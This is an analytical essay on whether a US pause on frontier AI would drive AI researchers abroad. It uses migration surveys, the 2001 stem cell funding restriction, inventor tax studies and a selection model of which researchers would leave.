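*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the clearest count of how many AI researchers stayed or moved. Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, started from an earlier sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019. Exactly 100 of them had a first degree from China and worked or studied at an American institution. In 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where those 100 were working.

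Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. They had plenty of reasons to leave during those years. The US government had restricted student visas and prosecuted several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed, while Chinese AI companies had become much better places to work.

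The survey answers imply a higher rate of leaving than in Carnegie's group. If each of the 63 percent of US residents who named a country had a 25 percent chance of moving, and nobody else moved, about 16 percent (0.63 × 0.25) would leave within three years. That is a minimum, because the question asked for chances above 25 percent. In Carnegie's group, only 13 percent had left after about six years.

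The true minimum may be much higher, because many respondents named several countries. Across the whole survey, about 440 people made 699 country choices. If every choice meant a 25 percent chance of moving there, the group would make about 175 international moves in three years, or 40 per 100 people. Some respondents probably ticked countries where they could imagine living, without checking whether the probabilities added up to a plausible total.

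We can compare figures for periods of different lengths by converting them to yearly rates. If a share *L* of a group leaves within *t* years at a constant rate, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − *L*)^(1/*t*). CSET's *Despite recent obstacles, majority of international AI PhDs want to work* reports that around 90 percent of foreign students who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed at first, and that more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from 1980 to 2024, reports that 25 percent of scientifically active people with American doctorates in science and engineering left within 15 years, and that the share was higher in AI.

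| Group in the United States | Share leaving | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, by their own estimate | At least 16% in three years | At least 5.6% |
| AI PhDs, by their own estimate | About 20% in three years | 7% |
| Chinese-origin AI researchers, observed | 13% in six years | 2.3% |
| International AI PhDs, observed | Less than 20% in five years | Less than 4.4% |
| All US-trained science and engineering PhDs, observed | 25% in 15 years | 1.9% |

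The observed rates are all lower than the stated ones, but the groups differ too much to conclude that researchers move a third or half as often as they predict. Everyone in Carnegie's group had a first degree from China, while the survey's US residents came from many countries, including the United States. Chinese researchers could return to a growing AI industry at home, which should have made leaving more attractive. But about 90 percent of Chinese students who came to the United States for doctorates had historically stayed long term.

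The two studies also measured different things. The survey would count a year of research in Zurich as a move. Carnegie compared people's employers in 2019 and 2025, so it would have missed someone who went to Zurich in 2021 and came back in 2023. It might also have counted a researcher who moved to an American company's London office as still at a US institution.

The pandemic, which respondents could not have foreseen in autumn 2019, stopped some moves. In early 2020 the United States barred foreigners who had recently been in China, and China soon restricted arrivals too. In late 2025, flights between the two countries were still below 30 percent of their pre-pandemic number. The count is also subject to chance, since 13 out of only 100 people is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 21 percent.

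Zwetsloot and colleagues suggested in 2021 that data on researchers' actual moves be collected to test how well their stated intentions predicted them. Nobody appears to have published such a follow-up for the people they surveyed. It would be fairly cheap, since most conference authors list their employers online, and it would show better than another opinion survey whether researchers who say they would emigrate actually do.

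### Returns to China and fewer arrivals

Even a low rate of leaving during a pause could matter, depending on who left, and an estimate of how many researchers would go does not measure their influence. Of the ten in Carnegie's group who returned to China, two founded companies, two took senior positions at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars and makes the Kimi models, which are among the best that anyone can download and modify.

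In 2026 the press reported more departures of senior people. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who worries that returning scholars take tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which research questions are most useful. The article also cites Carnegie's finding that 87 of the 100 had stayed. The reports and the finding are compatible, because departures can rise quickly from a low level while most people stay. Academics in other fields may also be leaving faster than those in AI.

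Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made the best-known recent move to China when he left the University of California, Berkeley, in 2026 to direct an AI laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He was not returning home, since he comes from a Palestinian family in Jordan and had made his career in the United States. Al Jazeera's *75 % منهم يفكرون بالمغادرة.. "نزيف عقول" في أمريكا بسبب سياسات ترمب* reports that he blamed a worsening research environment, funding cuts and the government's treatment of immigrants. In the 2019 survey, hardly anyone without a Chinese degree expected to move to China. Yaghi's case suggests that the offer of a whole laboratory can persuade such a person to move, though few people could expect one.

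Larger datasets show a bigger change among younger researchers. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports on an analysis by The Economist, which found that among authors at a leading AI conference with first degrees from China, a third had stayed there in 2019, compared with more than two thirds in 2025. The share who returned to China after a graduate degree abroad also more than doubled.

The Economist's result is compatible with Carnegie's because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had places in the United States, while The Economist compared different groups of authors at two conferences. The share of Chinese graduates working in China can rise sharply when more new students stay there, even if nobody who has settled in the United States returns. Sheehan and Zhuang think fewer Chinese researchers are coming to the United States. Between NeurIPS 2019 and NeurIPS 2022, the share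 of sampled authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, and the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent.

The American lead in AI talent may also have stopped growing, according to the consultancy BCG, which analysed data on the movements of 221 million graduates of all kinds in 2025. BCG could not tell whether the lead had levelled off temporarily or a longer change had begun.

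A pause could discourage researchers from moving to the United States before it caused many to leave. A Tsinghua graduate who wanted to train frontier models would have little reason to start a doctorate at Stanford if American law forbade that work. She would lose nothing by staying in Beijing, and no count of departures would include her. Over a ten-year pause, Chinese labs might gain more from such students staying than from established researchers leaving the United States.

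### American scientists since 2025

The turmoil in American science is a more recent case in which scientists' plans to move can be compared with their actual moves. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration delayed or ended thousands of research grants, put pressure on universities and tightened immigration rules. Many scientists lost project funding, although almost all of the research remained legal.

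In March 2025 *Nature* asked scientists in the United States whether they were considering leaving because of these disruptions. More than 1,200 of about 1,600 respondents (75 percent) said yes. Among postgraduate researchers, 548 of 690 (79 percent) did. Prevención Integral's *75% of US scientists who answered Nature poll consider leaving* (2025) reproduces the opening of *Nature*'s article, which includes the postgraduate figures.

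*Nature* recruited its respondents through its own website, newsletter and social media. *75% of scientists in US weigh leaving amid Trump 'disruptions to science'* (Rascius, 2025) quotes a *Nature* editor as saying that they were not a representative sample of American researchers. Scientists who were angry or had just lost a grant were presumably more likely to answer. "Considering" could also describe both someone preparing to move and someone who had once briefly looked into it.

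A more careful survey the same month found a much lower figure than *Nature*'s 75 percent. Agarwal's *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* describes how economists asked 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedical laboratories about their plans. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reports that 28 percent expected to leave the United States, compared with 7 percent in October 2024. The 7 percent figure came from respondents' memories of how they had felt, so they may have exaggerated the change. The difference in wording between the two surveys probably explains some of the gap between 28 and 75 percent.

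Nobody has counted how many scientists left. In October 2026 an Associated Press report, Los Angeles Times' *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts*, said there was "no way to quantify the overall change", although universities and professional groups were sure that departures had increased. The partial counts differ in what they measure:

- Business for Federal Research Funding Coalition's *Impact of Research Funding Uncertainty on Global Competitiveness* (2026) cites a March 2026 poll by the health news site STAT of nearly 1,000 researchers with money from the National Institutes of Health. Thirteen percent had lost researchers to institutions in other countries.
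- France's national recruitment programme had attracted 46 researchers by July 2026, according to Al Jazeera, and 89 percent of them came from American institutions. That is about 41 people. Al Jazeera also reports that China recruited 85 American scientists in 2025, without explaining whom that figure includes.
- Physicists who finished American doctorates in 2025 left the country at the highest rate in 30 years, AIP reports. Among US citizens, about 12 percent left, compared with 9 percent the year before. The rate for non-citizens nearly doubled.

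The 13 percent in the STAT poll is the share of laboratories that lost at least one person to a move abroad, not the share of researchers who moved. If every laboratory polled had ten members, and those 13 percent lost one each, only 1.3 percent of the researchers would have gone abroad. The true share could be higher, since some laboratories may have lost several people.

The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump* reports that more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, engineering or health left federal jobs in 2025, about 14 percent of the federal employees with such degrees. Most retired or resigned, and this widely reported figure doesn't show how many left the country. If a pause closed American AI projects, a similar number of departures could make headlines even if most of those people had taken other jobs nearby.

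The physics data provide the best evidence that intentions can turn into moves, a point AIP made when it compared its figures with the biomedical survey. But the share of biomedical researchers who expected to leave quadrupled, while departures rose by about a third among American physicists and less than doubled among non-citizens. The comparison is rough because the fields differ. New graduates can also move more easily than most researchers, because they have to find another job anyway.

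Some of those considering a move in March 2025 may not have left yet. Universities often take a year to fill a post, and families may wait for the end of a school year. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said she decided to move to Finland because of the cumulative effect of delayed grants, fears about school shootings and worries about future funding. The poll was only about 20 months old by late 2026, so the final number of departures could be considerably higher than current counts.

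### Why so many who consider leaving stay

The most obvious obstacle is a shortage of jobs abroad. *Scientific Talent in America* (2026), a summary by the Association of American Universities, reports that American scientists sent 32 percent more applications for foreign posts in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Aix-Marseille University in France received about 300 applications from the United States for around 15 funded places. Six people had arrived so far, according to an April 2026 New York Times article republished by TribLive. Paris-Saclay University said it could take only 10 or 12 senior Americans.

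Few people may leave even if many honestly tell a poll that they are considering it. Suppose that 75 percent of a group consider leaving, a fifth of those apply for a job abroad, a tenth of the applicants receive an offer and half of those accept. Only 0.75 percent of the original group would leave. When the number of places is fixed, greater interest mostly increases the number of applicants who are rejected. For example, Aix-Marseille would still have had about 15 places if 600 people had applied.

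Governments have tried to create more places for researchers. The business coalition counted recruitment efforts by 21 countries and the European Union, many of them aimed at fields that include AI. Canada's is the largest, at about $1.2 billion over 12 years, or $100 million a year across all fields of science. If leading AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, as Astral Codex Ten claims, a year of that funding would pay for only a handful of them.

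A company in a country without a pause could create jobs for researchers much faster than a university could. It might expect large profits from a researcher's next model, and it would face fewer competitors with the leading American labs closed. The number of scientists who left after 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how many frontier researchers would leave during a pause. A handful of foreign companies with money and computing power could hire the majority of the few hundred most important researchers.

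Pay also discourages many scientists from moving. Wali Malik, a robotics engineer who left Massachusetts to set up a laboratory in Vienna, estimated that research salaries there were a third lower than in the United States. Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist, accepted a pay cut to move from the University of California, Irvine, to University College London, according to WVPE's *After Trump's reelection, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K* (2026). An engineer at a frontier lab would normally lose much more pay by moving, but during a pause she would compare the foreign salary with what she could earn from permitted work.

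Peters' move also depended on her partner, an aerospace engineer who could find work in London. If her partner had been a lawyer licensed only in California, she might have answered *Nature*'s poll the same way but stayed in Irvine. A colleague at University College London had also told her about the post before the university advertised it, and Britain had made visas easier for scientists to get.

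Visa rules can force people to leave a country as well as keep them out of one. The 60-day limit can force H-1B holders who lose their jobs to leave the United States, while Canada offers them a faster route to permanent residence. Norway can issue residence permits to researchers in as little as a month. These differences in visa rules may help explain why departures rose faster among physicists who were not US citizens than among citizens. Since most top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, they might respond to a pause more like the non-citizen physicists.

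The Associated Press reports that many American scientists were also looking for new sources of funding or moving into industry. A biologist who loses a federal grant may be able to do similar work at an American drug company. Capabilities researchers would not have that option during a national pause, because the pause would bind every American employer.

Malik doubted that Europe could keep the people it attracted, because it lagged far behind the United States in computing power and in money for growing companies. He still recruited four scientists from leading American institutions to Vienna, where they could build a laboratory from scratch. If they don't have enough chips, a frontier researcher might decline to join them even if offered a generous salary and a quick visa.

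## Scientists who moved when one country restricted or taxed their work

Between 2001 and 2009, the United States restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. This is probably the closest precedent for a national AI pause, because the government singled out a promising field that other countries were eager to host. Newspapers expected leading scientists to emigrate. One famously did, but most of his colleagues stayed and found other funding. Economists have also studied how inventors respond when a place taxes them more heavily or makes it harder to change jobs. Few people leave where they are established, though the most successful seem more willing to.

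### What the United States restricted in 2001

Embryonic stem cells can multiply in a dish and develop into many kinds of mature cell. Researchers hoped to use them to treat illnesses such as Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes, but obtaining them usually meant destroying a human embryo. Levine (2006) explains how American policy developed in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*. From 1996 Congress barred federal spending on research that destroyed embryos, so a private company, Geron, paid for the work that first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. In 2000 the NIH offered to fund research on such cells if someone else had paid to extract them. In April 2001 it cancelled its first meeting to review applications, only days beforehand, because the new Bush administration wanted to review the policy.

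On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money for embryonic stem cell research could support work only on existing cell lines, each a stock of cells grown from a single embryo. He said more than 60 lines would qualify, but five years later the NIH had approved only 21. Laboratories had grown all of them on mouse cells, an outdated method that made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments.

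Under Bush's policy, scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, unless their state banned the research. The NIH also continued to fund work on adult stem cells. But losing NIH support was serious because the agency paid for most basic biomedical research at American universities.

### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

In July 2001, Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, announced that he would move to the University of Cambridge. He was one of only two US university scientists who had extracted stem cells from human embryos. Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001) reported that he wanted to continue his research "with public support" and that he had to suspend privately funded work on campus in April. American scientists told the paper that others might follow him.

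The Cambridge Stem Cell Institute attributes Pedersen's move to the sudden federal restriction, but he announced it more than three weeks before Bush's speech. According to Levine, Pedersen blamed political uncertainty that threatened his research. Some AI researchers might similarly leave while legislators were still debating a pause, and a count that started when the law took effect would miss them.

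UCSF worried that Pedersen's project would endanger its federal grants, so it planned to move his team off campus to a former dental laboratory in a shopping centre. Pedersen, a leading researcher, moved to Britain, but the laboratory he had built stayed in San Francisco. Technology Networks' *Nobel Prize Rockets Stem Cell Program to New Heights* reports that his team moved to the shopping centre and continued under another scientist, Susan Fisher.

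Britain later founded a £16.5 million stem cell centre in Cambridge with Pedersen as its director. According to Hunter's *UK to open stem cell center*, Pedersen expected to attract leading American researchers, but nobody appears to have published how many came. His departure also helped the scientists who stayed. Vaughan (2012) describes it as part of the "clarion call" for more non-federal funding that led Californians to approve $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004.

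### Levine's surveys of job offers and plans

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton University, studied whether other stem cell scientists were likely to follow Pedersen. In autumn 2005 he contacted 1,033 of them at American universities and nonprofit institutes. In January 2006 he asked 3,751 members of two scientific societies similar questions and kept only the answers of biomedical researchers who did not use stem cells. The second group's answers show how much scientists in less controversial fields wanted to move anyway.

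| | Stem cell scientists | Other biomedical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Usable responses | 365 | 1,029 |
| Response rate | 35% | 27% |
| Laboratory heads likely to leave their institution within three to four years | 34% | 21% |
| Junior researchers likely to do so | 73% | 79% |
| Junior researchers whose preferred destination was another country | 21% | 7% |
| Share of job offers that came from California | 34% | 11% |

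Levine reported in *Nature Biotechnology* that heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as those in other fields to have received a job offer in the previous year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12 percent had offers from both inside and outside the United States, compared with an implied 1.6 percent in other fields. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the results at length.

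Foreign institutions were therefore trying to recruit these scientists. But the offers don't show that scientists moved, and a new and fashionable field would have attracted offers even without the funding limits. Levine tried to separate the effect of restrictions from the field's popularity by comparing American states. He asked laboratory heads to rate how likely they were to leave, from 1 to 10. Working in a state that restricted embryo research or cloning was associated with a rating 1.1 points higher for stem cell scientists, after he adjusted for their age, tenure and birthplace and for general differences between states and fields. The difference is noticeable, but his model explained only a modest part of why people wanted to leave.

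Junior stem cell scientists' greater preference for a foreign destination may have little to do with the funding limits. Fifty-eight percent of them were born outside the United States, compared with 46 percent in the other fields, and Levine thought this probably explained the difference. He also surveyed only people who were working in the United States in 2005, so his sample excluded anyone who had already emigrated, including Pedersen.

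Most of the movement seems to have been within the United States. Among scientists who used embryonic stem cells or expected to, 89 percent put California among the three states where they would most like to work. Publication records from 1998 to 2008 suggest that changes in state and federal policy had a small but noticeable effect on where these scientists moved, and that the research shifted towards supportive states. Among American scientists, China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora, according to *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists*. Similarly, AI researchers without a Chinese degree seldom considered moving to China in 2019.

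### How most stem cell scientists stayed

Private money let many scientists continue their work in the United States, though with some inconvenience. When Renee Reijo Pera set up a laboratory at UCSF, she had to buy two of everything, including one microscope for federally funded work and another for a duplicate, privately funded laboratory next door, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Freeing Up Stem-Cell Research*. Other laboratories across the country did the same.

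States offered more money, but it was slow to arrive. California promised about $300 million a year for ten years, but lawsuits delayed its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006. New Jersey had awarded the country's first state grants four months earlier. For more than four years after Bush's speech, scientists who stayed had to rely on private donors, companies or the approved cell lines. Many were presumably waiting for the policy to change, which it did when President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in 2009.

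Meanwhile, American output of embryonic stem cell research was perhaps 35 to 40 percent lower than it would have been without the policy. Furman, Murray and Stern found that this effect lessened in later years, and that American papers written with foreign colleagues showed no long-term decline. Such collaborations may have let some scientists take part in research they could not fund at home without emigrating. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* reports that most of the world's stem cell scientists and companies were in the United States.

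### Taking an experiment abroad

Scientists can also take a restricted experiment abroad and come home afterwards. In August 1978, when the NIH's safety rules for recombinant DNA were still strict, Walter Gilbert of Harvard University flew to England with students and postdoctoral researchers to try to make bacteria produce human insulin. His group was racing others to do it first.

*Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (Chira, 1978) reported that Walter Gilbert's group could do the experiment only in Britain, because the rules there were less stringent. Gilbert's own account (DNA Learning Center, *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*) makes the trip sound like a search for suitable facilities. He brought what he called "a laboratory in a kit" on the plane, and the group worked for a month in the highest-containment laboratories at Porton Down, Britain's centre for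 research on biological weapons.

The experiment failed because a trace of rat DNA had contaminated the equipment, so the group got the rat insulin gene, which it had already copied. The following month, Genentech and its collaborators announced that they had produced human insulin in California. *A Scientific Race* (Gil, 1978) explains that they had built an artificial copy of the gene instead of using natural DNA. The NIH guidelines did not legally bind Genentech because it was a private company.

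Gilbert's trip would not have appeared in migration figures, since he was back at Harvard that autumn. An AI researcher could similarly spend a month at a foreign lab to test a forbidden training method, though any large training run that used the result would still have to take place in a country without a pause.

### How top inventors respond to taxes

Economists measure how strongly people respond to a cost with an elasticity. Here, it is the percentage change in the number of inventors living in a country when the net-of-tax rate changes by 1 percent. The net-of-tax rate is the share of each extra dollar that a high earner keeps, so if the top tax rate is 60 percent, the net-of-tax rate is 40 percent.

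Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used patent records from 1977 to 2000 to track inventors across eight rich countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. They focused on "superstars", the 1 percent with the most-cited patents, and compared them with less successful inventors, who were less likely to be affected by top tax rates. They estimated that a 1 percent rise in the share of income kept after top-rate tax increased the number of domestic superstars in a country by about 0.03 percent and the number of foreign superstars by about 1 percent.

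If an average country cuts its top tax rate from 60 to 50 percent, a superstar keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 40, or 25 percent more. Multiplying that 25 percent by the more precise foreign elasticity of 1.04 gives 26 percent more foreign superstars. The domestic elasticity of 0.03 gives 0.75 percent more domestic superstars, which Akcigit and colleagues round to 1 percent. After a cut of ten percentage points, the United States would keep 0.1 percent more of its own superstars and attract 18.3 percent more foreign ones.

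Much of the difference between these figures comes from where people already live, rather than from foreigners caring more about money. In the model, an inventor's elasticity for a given country is *a*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that she lives there and *a* measures how much superstars care about taxes. The estimate of *a* is about 1.24 for both domestic and foreign superstars. If someone is 97.6 percent likely to live in her home country, her elasticity for that country is 1.24 × 0.024, or about 0.03. A tax cut there can do very little to keep her because she was almost certain to stay anyway.

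A small elasticity therefore doesn't prove that few people would leave after a large shock. In the same model, if people keep only a fraction *r* of their former reward at home, the odds that they live there are multiplied by *r*ᵃ. If a pause cut the reward to a tenth, the odds of staying for people with a domestic elasticity of 0.03 would fall from about 40:1 to 2.3:1, and the share living abroad would rise from 2.4 percent to about 30 percent. With the American domestic elasticity of 0.003, only about 4 percent would live abroad.

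This is only an illustration, because the estimates come from much smaller changes in income. The American figure may also be too low for a pause. Inventors presumably stay in the United States partly because its companies offer the best jobs, and a pause would eliminate many of those jobs in frontier AI.

Countries without a pause might find it easiest to attract people who had not yet settled anywhere. A 1986 reform cut the top US tax rate from 50 to 28 percent. Annual growth in the number of foreign superstar inventors in the country then rose from 6.8 to 16.4 percent. Among foreign inventors ranked between the top 10 and 25 percent, whose taxes changed much less, growth stayed at around 12 percent.

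People can respond to such incentives only if they are free to leave. Before the Soviet Union collapsed, the number of top inventors of Russian ethnicity in a country was not clearly related to its top tax rate. Afterwards, the elasticity was about 1.15, close to that of foreigners in general. Revoking researchers' passports during a pause, the measure Dean Ball asked about, could likewise keep their elasticity near zero.

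### Michigan inventors and non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement prevents an employee from joining a competitor for a period after leaving, usually one or two years. Michigan had refused to enforce such agreements since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature accidentally repealed the ban while reforming competition law. Many employees had probably signed agreements that had no legal force at the time, and the repeal made these enforceable. *Regional disadvantage* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) treats the repeal as a natural experiment because it was unplanned.

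They used successive patents to identify inventors who had changed both employer and state, and compared Michigan with ten states that never enforced non-competes. The share of Michigan patents in their sample indicating that the inventor had moved to one of those states rose from 0.24 percent before the change to 0.32 percent afterwards. In the comparison states, the equivalent share fell from 0.20 to 0.13 percent. The risk of leaving Michigan therefore doubled relative to those states.

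Even after this doubling, only about one in 300 of these patents indicated a move to a state that did not enforce non-competes. None of the inventors needed a visa or a new language to move, and California had plenty of technology jobs. If so few moved within one country, a similar inconvenience would probably persuade even fewer to emigrate.

Marx and colleagues checked whether Michigan's economic troubles might explain the result. Ohio had a similar economy, but its inventors did not start leaving for the same states. Michigan's inventors also became less likely to move to states that enforced non-competes, so they were not simply leaving the region.

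The more valuable inventors, judged by citations to their patents, responded more strongly. Relative to the comparison states, the risk of leaving rose by 187 percent for inventors above the median and by 46 percent for the rest. Much of this gap came from a fall in moves among highly cited inventors in California and Connecticut. Without those two states, the gap was smaller, with increases of 76 and 25 percent. Inventors with many collaborators also left more often, perhaps because they heard about more jobs.

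If AI researchers behaved the same way, the few who left could include a disproportionate share of the people a foreign lab most wanted.

### How far these cases apply to AI

An AI pause would give researchers a stronger reason to leave than any of these measures. A superstar inventor facing a higher tax could still invent, and a Michigan engineer could keep her job. Stem cell scientists could continue their research in a shopping centre if they found a donor to fund it. A national pause would make it illegal for even a privately funded laboratory to do the banned research, in California or any other state. Some of the stem cell scientists who moved between states, or stayed because of state money, might have emigrated if the whole country had banned their work.

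*Policy driven changes in animal research practices*, a survey that used the Netherlands as an example, asked researchers what they would do if their country no longer allowed their research. Most said they would consider moving to another institute, state or country. This answer combines very different moves, since changing institutes within the same country would not help someone whose research was illegal there.

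*Multiscale impact of researcher mobility* cites a large study in which researchers were less likely to relocate if they had recently won competitive funding or had children in high school. A pause would take away funding for capabilities research but would not change researchers' family circumstances.

The need for colleagues and equipment would discourage many AI researchers from leaving. When Levine gave heads of stem cell laboratories a list of eight possible reasons for moving, 37 percent chose the strength of the collaborator network as the most important, and only 15 percent chose state funding. A capabilities researcher might therefore stay if her team stayed, or follow quickly if several members left together.

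Frontier AI also needs far more capital than stem cell research did. Pedersen's £16.5 million centre cost about $30 million. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 960 H100 chips, with nothing left for electricity or buildings. Those chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under two weeks, but a frontier run of 10²⁶ would take more than three years. A government that wanted to attract AI researchers with a new institute, as Britain did with Pedersen, would have to spend far more or find a company that already had the chips.

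Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes if their employer did much of its research there. A similar tie to their employer should help keep AI researchers in the United States while their company's main laboratory is still a good place to work. A pause would weaken that tie by stopping the laboratory's most ambitious projects, though a company might preserve some of it by giving researchers safety work.

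Inventors at multinational companies were more likely than other inventors to take advantage of lower taxes elsewhere. Marx and colleagues describe an engineer in New York whose former employer threatened to enforce a non-compete. The company that wanted to hire him changed its offer to a job in its California office. An AI company with a laboratory in a country that had not paused development could make its American staff a similar offer, and the staff would already know some of their colleagues there.

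## Whether the researchers who leave would be the least concerned about safety

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that if the researchers who moved abroad during a pause were the least careful, even a small number could do harm. The argument is plausible, because someone who fears AI has less reason to move abroad to keep building it. But visas, families and job offers would also affect who left, and some of the most worried researchers believe they should build AI themselves. The researchers who left would probably be less concerned than those who stayed, though perhaps only slightly.

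### Belrose's argument

Belrose's "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" lists ten likely consequences of a pause, including "a brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to labs in countries without one. Belrose assumed that some Western countries would pause while others continued at a somewhat slower pace. She thought a worldwide agreement very unlikely because each country would gain so much by staying out.

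Belrose added that these researchers might not have to emigrate, because they could work remotely from home in the West. She also expected illegal labs to form inside the countries that paused. These labs would use computing power abroad to avoid detection and would presumably care less about safety than legal ones.

She gave no evidence for the brain drain and said that some of her predictions were probably wrong. Her case against a pause doesn't depend on the brain drain, because she also argued that a pause would harm research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). She added that chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance dangerously fast once it ended.

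The claim about who would leave needs four things to be true:

- Some researchers would leave, or would work remotely for a foreign lab.
- Concern about safety makes a researcher less willing to continue.
- Concerned researchers have no other reasons to leave that are strong enough to cancel this out.
- The people who leave matter to AI progress.

Decent evidence suggests that some researchers would leave and that their departure would matter. A few percent of AI researchers leave the United States each year even without a pause, and highly cited inventors seem more willing to move than others. *Self-Selection of Emigrants* (2018) used records covering the whole Danish population and found that emigrants had tended to earn more before they left than people who stayed. It is much less certain how concern about safety would affect who leaves.

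### When a researcher would leave

Suppose that a researcher leaves when

*g* > *c* + *d*.

Here *g* is what she would gain by continuing her work abroad instead of taking the best legal job at home, including pay, status and how interesting the work is. The burden of moving, *c*, includes things like visas, distance from relatives and her partner's career, and *d* is the weight she places on the danger of continuing.

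If continuing is worth $2 million to an engineer and moving would cost her the equivalent of $1.5 million, she leaves if *d* is below $500,000. A colleague with the same figures who puts *d* at $1 million stays. If both could work remotely at almost no cost, both would continue. Remote work could therefore add people who are more worried to the group that continues, unless the law also punished remote work for foreign labs.

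The weight on danger, *d*, depends both on how dangerous a researcher thinks AI is and on how she thinks her move would affect that danger. She may put the chance of extinction at 20 percent but believe that the foreign lab would build the same system without her, in which case *d* could be close to zero. If she thinks she would make the lab safer, *d* is negative and the danger becomes a reason to go. A survey that covers only the probability of catastrophe would miss the effect she expects to have on it.

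### How different the leavers could be

In an invented example, a country that pauses has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom are concerned about safety. If 2 percent of the concerned researchers and 8 percent of the rest leave, 6 of the 62 who leave are concerned about safety. That is about 10 percent, compared with 30 percent of the original group.

| Invented example | Concerned | Not concerned | Share concerned |
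|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Leave | 6 | 56 | 10% |
| Stay | 294 | 644 | 31% |

The 62 researchers who leave are much less concerned about safety than the original 1,000, but losing so few hardly changes the overall level of concern among the 938 who stay. A government might conclude that the pause had not affected the balance of opinion unless it also surveyed the researchers who left.

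The odds that a leaver is concerned about safety equal the odds in the original group multiplied by the ratio of the concerned researchers' leaving rate to the others' rate. Here that is 3/7 × 2/8, or 3 concerned leavers for every 28 others. If both rates were half as high, 31 people would leave and 3 of them would be concerned, which is still about 10 percent. Low migration therefore doesn't refute Belrose's claim, although it limits the damage.

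Even in this example, calling the leavers "the least safety-conscious" would be an exaggeration. Most of them are unconcerned, but 92 percent of unconcerned researchers stay. The result also depends on the assumption that unconcerned researchers are four times as likely to leave as concerned ones. If both groups left at the same rate, 30 percent of the leavers would be concerned, and if the two rates were swapped, 63 percent would be.

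### What Borjas's model of migration adds

The economist George Borjas studied a similar question about skill in *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants* (1987), which asked whether migrants are more or less able than the people they leave behind. In his model, people move if the extra earnings abroad would exceed the cost of moving. Who moves then depends on *k*, the spread of earnings abroad divided by the spread at home, and *ρ*, the correlation between what a person can earn in each country. *ρ* is close to 1 if the same people would do well in both.

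| Condition | Who leaves |
|---|---|
| *k* > 1 and *ρ* > 1/*k* | People who earn more than average at home and would also do so abroad |
| *k* < 1 and *ρ* > *k* | People who earn less than average at home and would also do so abroad |
| *ρ* below both *k* and 1/*k* | People who earn less than average at home but would earn more than average abroad |

A country that rewards skill more generously than its neighbours attracts their most skilled people, because they have the most to gain. If it instead protects low earners better, it attracts the least skilled. Borjas calls a third case "refugee sorting", in which the people who leave do badly at home but well abroad. His example is entrepreneurs who move to a market economy after a new Communist government has confiscated their property.

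A pause would resemble refugee sorting for some AI researchers, because those who know how to run enormous training runs would lose the best use of that skill at home but could still use it abroad. Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour might be in as much demand at home as before. Borjas, Bronars and Trejo similarly found, in *Self-Selection and Internal Migration in the United States*, that the young Americans most likely to leave their state were those whose skills least matched what it rewarded.

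Capabilities researchers would therefore leave more often than safety researchers even if all of them were equally worried about AI. Since people who choose safety work are presumably more worried on average, those who left would be less concerned than those who stayed. Belrose could be right about the pattern even if attitudes to danger affected hardly anyone's decision.

We can apply Borjas's method to safety concern itself. Suppose that *g*, *c* and *d* each vary between researchers and roughly follow a bell curve. The leavers will then place less weight on the danger than the average researcher whenever

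Var(*d*) + Cov(*d*, *c*) > Cov(*d*, *g*).

The variance, Var(*d*), measures how much researchers differ in the weight they place on danger. A covariance is positive when people with high values of one quantity tend to have high values of the other. If concern is unrelated to both gains and moving costs, both covariances are zero and the leavers are always less concerned. The leavers are more concerned only if worried researchers have considerably more to gain from leaving or find it considerably easier to move.

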